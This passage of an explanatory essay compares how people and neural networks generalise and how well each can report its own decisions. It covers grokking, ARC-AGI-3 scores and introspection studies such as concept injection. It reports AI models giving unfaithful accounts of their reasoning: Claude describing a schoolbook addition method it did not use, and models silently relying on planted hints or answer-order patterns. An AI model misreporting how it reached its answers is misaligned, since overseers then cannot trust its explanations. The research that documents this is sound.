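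People varied more than these networks. With the small shift, 47.5% of people switched to the new rule when they returned to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people "lumpers" and the rest "splitters". Lumpers were better at working out winter positions they had never been shown, with an average accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for splitters. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions, and they correctly remembered whether they had first seen a plant early or late in the experiment 90% of the time, compared with 76% for lumpers.

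The researchers could produce both types of network by changing the size of the initial random weights. Networks that started with small weights resembled lumpers, and those that started with large weights resembled splitters. The researchers acknowledge that the size of these weights has no direct counterpart in the brain, and they did not record brain activity. Still, the results suggest that forgetting in this task is not just a fault of machines. A learner who uses one rule for many cases can apply it to new ones, but forgets more when the rule changes.

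### Variety and repetition

People can deal with a new example by remembering a similar case or by applying a rule. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) studied what makes a learner prefer one or the other. Participants saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. One picture in the ring matched the one in the middle, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture. Each picture also had the same correct digit throughout training, so people could discover the three-step rule or memorise which digit went with each picture.

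When every training picture was new, people learned the rule and got 85.7% of answers right with unfamiliar pictures. When a single picture came up in 139 of the 150 trials, they scored 17.0% with unfamiliar pictures, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, but 97.4% when recalling the digits of pictures they had seen.

Transformers showed the same trade-off. They store memorised digits in their weights, but a trained transformer applies the three-step rule to new pictures by using the ring in front of it, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and chatbots use it to follow a pattern that you show them for the first time in your message. About a third of people and about three-fifths of transformers learned both methods from a mixture of repeated and varied pictures.

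The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repeated ones later applied the rule better than those who had the reverse order, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. Transformers learned whichever method suited the first half of training, then lost it as they learned the other. A good order did help networks in the bug experiment, but those networks continued to see plenty of ordinary bugs after the exceptions arrived, while the transformers switched completely from one kind of training to the other. Order has also helped little in language modelling. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield note that many entrants in the first BabyLM round tried ordering their text from easy to hard, without much success.

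Each transformer trained on 5,000 batches of 128 examples, or 640,000 in total, while people needed only 150. The instructions also told people that there was a rule to discover, but the transformers could not be told this. So the study shows that variety and repetition affect people and transformers in the same directions, but not that the two learn equally fast or in the same way. The researchers warn against concluding that both use the same algorithm.

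### Direct fit

Hasson and colleagues argue that varied examples are so useful because brains and networks both adjust a huge number of connections until they fit a huge number of examples, and then handle each new case based on similar ones they have already learned from. They call this "direct fit" and compare it to evolution, which fits animals to their surroundings without any understanding of either.

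The theory depends on the difference between interpolation (predicting cases that lie among the examples) and extrapolation (predicting cases beyond them). Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and a learner has seen its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The learner doesn't know the formula and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. At x = 2.5, this gives 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. But extending the last line to x = 6 gives 24, well short of the true value of 36.

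More examples from the same range help the learner interpolate but don't help it much to extrapolate. With a point at every tenth between 0 and 3, the error halfway between two points falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. Extending the last line to 6 now gives 26.7, which is still far too low. The learner needs examples from around 6 to do well there. If it has seen enough of the range it will ever meet, it may never have to extrapolate.

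Hasson and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of about 180,000 weights, which they trained on 10,000 points from a wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed outside it. They then trained the same network on an irregular curve with no simple formula, between −15 and 15, and it predicted new points on that curve well too.

A network can fit its training examples without learning anything that generalises. In an experiment that Hasson and colleagues describe, researchers shuffled the labels on a set of pictures, and a network still memorised nearly all of them but learned nothing that helped with new pictures. When trained with the correct labels, the same network did well on new pictures. According to the theory, this is because similar things in the world usually belong together, and a learner can exploit this without being able to state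 any rule.

Face recognition shows how the theory might apply to people. One successful network was trained on 200 million photographs of eight million people. A person knows about 5,000 faces, and people are often worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they seldom see. Hasson and colleagues predict that the network would make more human-like mistakes if it were trained on a selection of faces like the one a person sees. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it.

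### Difficulties for direct fit

It is hard to say what lies "among" the examples when each has many features. With one feature, such as the size of a flat, a new flat has a 98% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of 99 flats chosen in the same way. With 100 unrelated features, the chance of falling within the range on all of them is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Even a flat within every range may combine the features in an unfamiliar way. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never lie among the old ones in the strict geometric sense.

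Hasson and colleagues can reply that the relevant similarity is inside the network, which reduces a photograph of a face to far fewer numbers than the photograph has pixels. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever a network succeeds on a new case, one can say that the case must have been similar to earlier ones in some way.

People also generalise from very little. The seven-month-olds who heard two minutes of sentences like "ga ti ga" recognised the pattern in new syllables, and adults continue a straight line beyond the points they have seen. Hasson and colleagues accept that human thought at its best finds rules that apply far beyond experience, as in mathematics. They think this ability must develop out of direct fit, but say nobody yet knows how.

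### A network that found a rule

Networks can sometimes find exact rules as well. The best-understood case is modular addition, which people use when they work out that five hours after nine is two on a 12-hour clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a small transformer to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After thousands more rounds of training on the same sums, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Researchers at OpenAI had discovered this delayed success, known as "grokking", a few years earlier.

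Nanda's group worked out how the network did it. It turned the two numbers, a and b, into angles on a circle, A and B, and combined them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

The network also used the matching formula for the sine. It then scored each possible answer c, which has its own angle C, as cos(A + B − C). This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer.

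A single circle leaves little room for error, because the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore used several circles and went round each in steps of a different size. A wrong answer that is close on one circle is further off on the others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total score.

The researchers found this method by breaking the network's weights down into waves, a technique called Fourier analysis. A few wave frequencies accounted for nearly everything in the weights that represent the input numbers, a simple result that there would be no reason to expect if the network had only memorised a list of sums. The same frequencies appeared in the hidden units and in the weights leading to the output. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the calculation, the network could no longer add, but it still could when they removed everything else. They also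 found that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually for a long time before the sudden improvement.

This is a problem for the claim that networks only compare new cases with nearby examples. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes next to 6, so it had no nearby sums to compare until it had arranged the numbers in circles itself. Hasson and colleagues say that any rule that appears in a network is a by-product of regular training data, and that the network does not use it to extrapolate. The rule here did come from the data, but the removal experiments show that the network used it to get its answers.

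They are still right about extrapolation in one sense. The network had seen every number from 0 to 112 during training, though not every combination of them, and it can't add on a clock with 114 hours. Training also doesn't always lead to the same rule, as Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found later in 2023 when they showed that some similar networks add in a different way. So gradient descent can produce an exact method, but we have to look inside a network to know whether it has.

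### Learning unfamiliar games

If networks could only interpolate, they should do badly at tasks unlike anything in their training. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to measure how well systems handle such tasks, using simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all the games. A system's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it can't do well just by trying everything.

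The leading models did very badly on it at first. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score at the test's release in March 2026 as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7%. Such models can therefore learn new games, despite the low scores in March.

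The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and helps manage what it remembers. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and so allows a fair comparison. The higher score used memory features that OpenAI designed. Managing memory well is part of learning a game, but the difference between the scores means that neither measures the network alone.

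A high score shows that a system can work out an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a person, but not that it needed as little experience overall, because the score doesn't count experience from before the game began. GPT-6 Astra may have trained on many similar games, as well as on an enormous amount of text. People also benefit from earlier experience. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies. One group of people needed about two minutes to finish the original game, while a separate group took more than 20 minutes to finish the altered one.

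A model's weights also normally stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about a game is learned in context. Unless the software saves notes, the model has to learn the same game again the next day, whereas a person usually remembers how to play. To find out whether a model learns a game as people do, researchers would have to compare the mistakes both make while learning and what each retains after learning another game, as Holton and colleagues did in their task with imaginary plants.

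## What people and language models can report about their own decisions

The popular claim assumes that neither people nor networks can say how they reach their answers, and tries to explain why. The experiments with invented grammars cast some doubt on this assumption, because people recognised more than they could describe. Other psychologists have studied more ordinary decisions, such as which stockings to buy or which home to rent, and researchers now ask language models similar questions.

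A person or model can explain a decision correctly without introspecting. If a man says he drank three glasses of water because he was thirsty, he may know this by introspection, but anyone watching him could have guessed it. The better experiments therefore test for privileged access, which means having information about oneself that an observer who has seen the same behavior lacks.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

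*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), is the best-known case against introspection. It reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People sometimes know what was in front of them and what they chose, but don't know that the first affected the second.

In one experiment, researchers pretended to run a consumer survey in a shopping mall and asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one.

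The researchers then asked people why they had chosen that pair. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. People gave other reasons, such as a better knit, but that can't explain why they favoured the right-hand pair, because every pair had the same knit. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere and plausible account of one's own reasons that does not match what caused the behaviour.

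Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, found a similar mistake in how people judge each other. They filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Viewers of the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while viewers of the cold one found them irritating. Yet those who saw the cold interview thought his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, rather than the other way around.

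Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by relying on common theories about why people do things, rather than by observing the actual causes. Most people know that shoppers care about quality, for example, but few know that shoppers favour the right-hand end of a row. Such theories therefore give the correct answer only when the real cause is obvious. If this is right, an outsider who knows the same theories should be able to explain your choices about as well as you can.

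The stocking experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose a shopper handles the pairs from left to right, and the last one feels slightly softer to her. She may be reporting her impression accurately when she says she chose it for its softness, even though she has missed what caused that impression. Ben Newell and David Shanks made a related objection in their 2014 review, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment rest on a mistaken view of what introspection should reveal. The experiment shows that people can overlook an influence on their choice and offer reasons that don't explain it. But the pairs were identical, so we need a different experiment to find out whether people know their reasons when the options really differ.

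### A hundred homes to rent

Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They recruited 300 people online, who each made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes. A table described the homes by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

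An attribute weight is how much a decision-maker cares about one feature of an option. It is unrelated to the connection weights in a network. Suppose a woman choosing between two homes gives size an attribute weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen.

Home A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

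Home B: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

She chooses home A. The researchers worked backward from each person's 100 choices to find the attribute weights that best predicted those choices. For example, someone who repeatedly gives up a good kitchen for a little more space must care a lot about size.

They also allowed for the shortcuts some people take, such as looking at only one attribute, counting everything they care about equally, or noting which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants across the studies used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look more ignorant of their own reasons than they were.

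For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the attribute weights she reported and those that fitted her choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, while 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a second study, where each participant saw a different set of homes, and 0.57 in a third, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

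These figures somewhat overstate how well people know their own decisions. About half the participants in the studies of homes chose by a single attribute, so they could get a nearly perfect correlation just by naming it. Without them, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films was 0.52. People might also have scored well because they knew which attributes they had ignored, which is easier than knowing how much each of the others mattered. But when the researchers counted only each person's three most important attributes, the averages were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

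People were worse at describing their method. Only 35% and 36% of participants in the two studies of homes, and 47% in the study of films, correctly said which shortcuts they had and hadn't used. If they had guessed, about 17% would have been right.

The researchers also described the task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 between the reported and fitted attribute weights for homes. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value. Their average prediction for people's knowledge of their method, 36%, was much closer to the actual result.

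### Whether an observer could have known

To test for privileged access, Morris and colleagues recruited new participants as observers. Each observer saw all the choices one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that participant's attribute weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned more money if they were accurate.

The observers still did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes (0.17 lower) and 0.32 for films (0.25 lower). This gap is evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view, at least for choices of this kind, because the observers had the same common theories and had seen the same choices. But the observers' accuracy also shows that people could have achieved much of their own accuracy without introspection, especially for homes.

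The researchers think introspection is the most likely explanation for the participants' advantage, but accept that they haven't ruled out the alternatives. Participants might have relied on what they already knew about themselves instead of observing their decisions. A woman who has always hated cramped rooms can report that size mattered to her without remembering anything about how she made these 100 choices. If this explained the results, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers who resembled the person they were judging in age and other characteristics did no better either.

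They suggest a stronger test: changing how someone chooses in a way that no theory would predict, then seeing whether she reports the change. Subtle visual cues can affect such choices. If she correctly described a cue's effect, she could hardly have guessed it from what she already knew about herself.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nobody knows why. Questionnaires about self-reflection and insight didn't predict it, so people who feel that they understand themselves may be no more accurate than those who don't. The experiment also made introspection easier than it often is, because the table listed everything that could matter. Someone visiting a real flat may be influenced by the weather or the smell of the hallway and never think of either as a reason.

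For this reason, the results don't contradict the stocking experiment. A woman can know that she cares about the size of a home and still not notice that she favours whatever is on the right. Morris and his colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and randomised the position of the two homes so that position wouldn't affect their results. People do confabulate, but they can also report some of how they decide.

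### Random preferences for a language model

Adam Morris later helped put a similar question to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A model can say sensible things about what matters in a flat by repeating what people usually say, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave the models preferences that nobody would guess.

They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works. The new examples were choices made on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's choices depended on five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. They trained the models on 50 choices for each character but never gave them the weights.

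The researchers then checked what the models had learned. Each model made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers estimated the attribute weights that best explained those choices. The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to say how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their earlier choices. The weights they reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that fitted their decisions. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models were not just relying on common opinions about flats.

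In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report more accurately by showing them the correct attribute weights for half the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated this. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't supplied, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The result for the new characters is harder to interpret, because common sense can contribute to both the choice and the report. For example, a model may pick the cheaper cereal for Jean Valjean because he is poor, and report that price matters to him for the same reason.

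None of this shows that the models introspected, and Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test for that. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught the models some facts about Macbeth. A person who has read 50 of his choices can tell you that he likes low ceilings without introspecting, because she is describing someone else.

The experiment also had no observer like those Morris and his colleagues used for people. The original models were a good check on common sense, but they had never seen Macbeth's choices. A different model that had seen them might have described his preferences just as well. Researchers would have to make that comparison to show privileged access.

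### Why 0.80 and 0.75 can't be compared

The trained models' correlations of about 0.75 measure something different from people's 0.80 for homes, although Plunkett and colleagues suggest that the closeness of these figures means the models are about as accurate as people. The human figure is an average of separate correlations, one for each person, while each model's figure is a single correlation across 500 attributes, five for each character. Reporting every attribute weight at half its true size doesn't lower a person's own correlation, but a model's overall correlation falls if it does this for some characters and not for others.

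The tasks differed too. People described their own preferences just after making 100 choices, which they could remember. The models had to describe preferences that somebody else had chosen at random, in a new conversation where they couldn't see their decisions. This probably made the task harder for the models. On the other hand, the models reached 0.74 and 0.75 only after practising with the correct answers, while the people had no practice. About half the people choosing homes had only one attribute to name.

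A fair comparison would give people and language models the same random preferences and the same amount of practice. For instance, people could learn Macbeth's taste in flats from examples and then describe it. But that would test how well they can describe a taste they have learned, not whether they know their own reasons.

### Describing one method while using another

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it adds 36 and 59. They traced how the model does the sum using mechanistic interpretability, which means inspecting and altering a network's internal activity to work out what its parts compute.

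One part of the calculation estimated that the answer was around 92. Another part worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got this answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The shoppers who chose stockings did much the same thing. They knew the reasons people usually give for such a choice, and the model had been trained on many explanations of how to add. Both gave a standard explanation instead of describing what had really happened. The explanations were reasonable, since quality is a good reason to choose stockings and carrying is a good way to add.

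However, people are usually good at reporting how they do mental arithmetic. Morris and colleagues give its steps as an example of something people experience consciously. A child who says she carried the 1 probably did. The model gave a wrong answer to a question that a child could have answered truthfully, so its mistake isn't evidence that it has the same blind spots as people. It had learned both to add and to explain addition, but predicting the next word of a text doesn't require the explanation to match the model's own method.

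*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example even closer to the stockings case. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions too, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In later work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, models used hints planted in the question but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases.

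The models may have been able to report these influences even though they didn't mention them, just as a person may leave out a reason because she doesn't think to mention it. Asking directly is a better test of what someone can report, and Nisbett and Wilson did this when they asked shoppers whether position had mattered.

### Looking for privileged access in models

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour better than an observer can. They trained one model to predict what it would do in imaginary situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself more accurately, so it had some information about itself that the second model lacked.

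The model may have got this information simply by working out its answer silently and then describing it. If someone asks whether you would accept an invitation, you can consider it and find that you would. You have then predicted your own behaviour without learning what made you decide. The models in Binder's experiment likewise reported what they would do, but not why.

Other apparent successes disappeared when researchers compared the model with an outside observer. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature. Siyuan Song and colleagues repeated the test but told the model what kind of sentence to write. The model generally reported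 a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. Another model could estimate the temperature just as well from the text, so the first model had apparently been judging its own writing as any reader would.

Song's group also asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

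In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two classes by the internal activity each produced in a model. After seeing some examples, the model could often tell which class a new sentence belonged to, which looked like awareness of its own activity. But a simple program with access only to the sentence's words did at least as well. When Singh and his colleagues used classes unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to little better than it would have got by always choosing the more common class.

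Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their internal activity, rather than report it. They asked models to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and gave them a score after each repetition. The score depended on the model's internal activity, such as how "positive" it looked, but the models weren't told this. People can learn to change their brain activity from such scores. In the main example, the models' activity became more positive even when the researchers rewarded the opposite or gave random scores. Some models showed real effects in some settings, but these were small and inconsistent. This doesn't settle whether models can introspect, because a system might be able to report a state that it can't control.

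### Injecting a concept

Morris and his colleagues suggested changing how someone decides in a way she couldn't guess, then checking whether she reports the change. This is difficult with people, but engineers can change a network's internal activity directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with the company's Claude models, in experiments first published in October 2025. He calls the method concept injection (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

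As a model reads a text, its units produce numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded these while asking a model to tell him about a particular word, such as "bread". He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. What remained was a pattern that represented bread:

pattern for bread = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He could then add this pattern to the model's activations while it was dealing with a different text:

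altered activations = ordinary activations + strength × pattern for bread

The new text had nothing about bread in it. In it, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, say that there was an injected thought and name the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before using the word for the concept. An injected concept can make a model use that word for no apparent reason, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. This happened in one trial, when a model denied that anything was unusual, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injection.

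The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, met these conditions in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most effective strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. These control trials are necessary because a model that reports an injection in 20% of all trials, whether or not there is one, isn't detecting injections.

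In most attempts, models failed to report the injection. They often missed weak injections, and strong ones could make their answers nonsensical. Sometimes an injection affected a model's answer even though the model didn't report it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", one model denied having any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might have made the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. The injection might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and saying yes would have let it bring bread up. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected 18% of 50 injections.

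The explanation at the start mattered, though. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that the model recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread at an earlier point, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used something from its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own. Its answer was still false, because Lindsey had written the word, so a system can draw on its internal states and still give a false account of what it did.

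Lindsey doesn't claim that these models have human-like self-awareness, and he stresses that they usually fail. He also suspects that models make up many of the details. One model described an injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment could confirm only that a thought had been injected and what it was about.

### Sensing that something is wrong

Singh and colleagues pointed out that, in this experiment, the model's internal state was unusual whenever its activations had been tampered with and normal otherwise. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would therefore have got the same results as one that could detect tampering.

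To separate the two, they added "gaslighting" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say somehow related to that concept. This would push the model towards the concept, but nobody altered its activations. Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude, so the researchers used models whose weights are public.

When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had. They reported some of the real injections and gave very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also reported injections when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed. The researchers then added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, also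 failed this version.

This is good evidence that these models don't recognise injections as such, but weaker evidence that they can't detect their own states. A model that has been told it is obsessed with volcanoes presumably has a lot of unusual activity related to volcanoes. If it reports an injected thought about them, it is wrong about where the thought came from but may be right that it is there. Similarly, someone can be right that she has a stomach ache but wrong about which food caused it. Singh and his colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it.

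They also want evidence of more than privileged access. In their strict sense, a system introspects only if it represents something about its own internal states, rather than merely reacting to them. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed a certain level. It would often be right, but it would only be reacting, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke. Correct answers alone can't rule this out, so researchers would also need to examine how the model produces its reports. The same is true of people. Morris and his colleagues showed that people know more about their own choices than observers do, but didn't show how people know it.

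### Apples

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) asked whether models can identify an injected concept or only detect that something was injected. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

Both models detected injections much more often than they named the injected concept. Qwen's average detection rate reached 54% at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most about 14% of trials at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

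About 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The models mostly guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. A model that vaguely detected the concept should instead make related mistakes, such as "toast" for "bread".

The correct guesses may not have come from introspection either. An injection makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, so if it continues while the model is answering, it may produce the right word without any introspection. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Wrong guesses also appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after as many as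 43. The delay may be the time it took for the injection to outweigh the tendency to say "apple".

If Claude works the same way, Lindsey's 20% overstates what it could detect about the content of an injection. He required the model to report an injection before naming the concept, but the model could have sensed only that something was odd and then said "bread" because the injection made that word more likely.

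Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model detects something, then makes up a description of it. Lederman and Mahowald still count the detection as introspection, but Singh and his colleagues would not, because their stricter definition requires more than a general sense that something is unusual.

Even the raw detection rates overstate the effect. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection when asked about another model, so there it may only have become more inclined to say yes. At one of the best settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about injections into itself than to any of these others, so the effect remains at some settings.

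### Replies and later tests

Experimenters can avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking questions that can't be answered with "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that, in a small version of Llama, injections made "yes" more likely whatever the question was. Its experiments therefore inject a concept while the model reads one of several sentences, then ask which sentence it was. Models with at least two or three billion connection weights could identify the sentence, including members of Google's newer Gemma 4 family, while those with one billion did no better than chance. This method doesn't answer the objection about anomalies, though, because a model could succeed just by picking the sentence that seemed odd.

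Another reply is that detecting anomalies may be part of a more general ability. In 2026 Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others studied the mechanism that models use to report anomalies. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) then found that the same components also help a trained model report signals that arise in it naturally. Injection experiments may therefore reveal a mechanism that models also use in ordinary conditions. But these models had been specially trained for the task, and the study didn't compare them with a second model trained to predict the same reports, so whether they have privileged access remains an open question here too.

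*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. The researchers either show the model a picture of something or inject the concept of it, then ask whether there was an injection, what the model was thinking about and what it could see. This separates detecting an injection from identifying its content, and both of these from mistaking the concept for something in the picture. Without any injection, Gemma 3 27B correctly named 147 of the 150 test images, so if it confuses an injected dog with a real photograph, poor image recognition is unlikely to be the reason.

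*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The figures for Claude are also getting old, because Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Only people with access to the activations of later Claude models can repeat the experiments on them.

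Studying how a model's reports are connected to its decisions may be more useful. GPT-4o's choices of flats for Macbeth would be a good test case. If the activity that makes the model choose a flat with a low ceiling for him also produces its statement that he likes low ceilings, then altering that activity should change both the choice and the statement. If fine-tuning instead taught the model to choose for Macbeth and separately to describe him, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other.

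## Whether pattern learning explains why both are hard to read

People and language models can report some of how they decide, but neither they nor the researchers who study them from outside can give a full account. Learning from patterns explains the researchers' difficulty better than it explains the gaps in self-report, though the popular claim is that it accounts for both.

### From fitting to opacity

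*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) begins by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one, but they can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

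Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network is hard to read because training fills it with information about a complicated world. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. Everyday knowledge is even harder to reduce to rules. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and the ones in a famous song are red. No principle predicts these facts, so anyone who knows them must have stored them separately, and people know about some 30,000 kinds of object. A system that performs as well as a person therefore has to contain a lot of information that can't be reduced to a short list of rules.

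Hasson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theory of direct fit, in which a learner with enough adjustable connections doesn't need a rule that a person could state. The brain has plenty of connections for this. They estimate that each cubic millimetre of cortex has about 50,000 neurons with 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or 300 million synapses.

Hasson and colleagues nevertheless call artificial networks "glass boxes", because engineers know a network's layout, learning rule, goal and all its weights. In their view, people call a network a black box only because they expected to find readable rules inside. Hasson and colleagues add that biologists understand evolution even though they can't predict what will be alive in a million years.

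This is a fair point about what a science of learning can achieve, but it answers a different question. The training recipe explains how a network became good at recognising cats, not why it called a particular photograph a cat. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, makes the same complaint about calling networks "just statistics". That description is true in the way that rivers are just water, which explains almost nothing about any given river.

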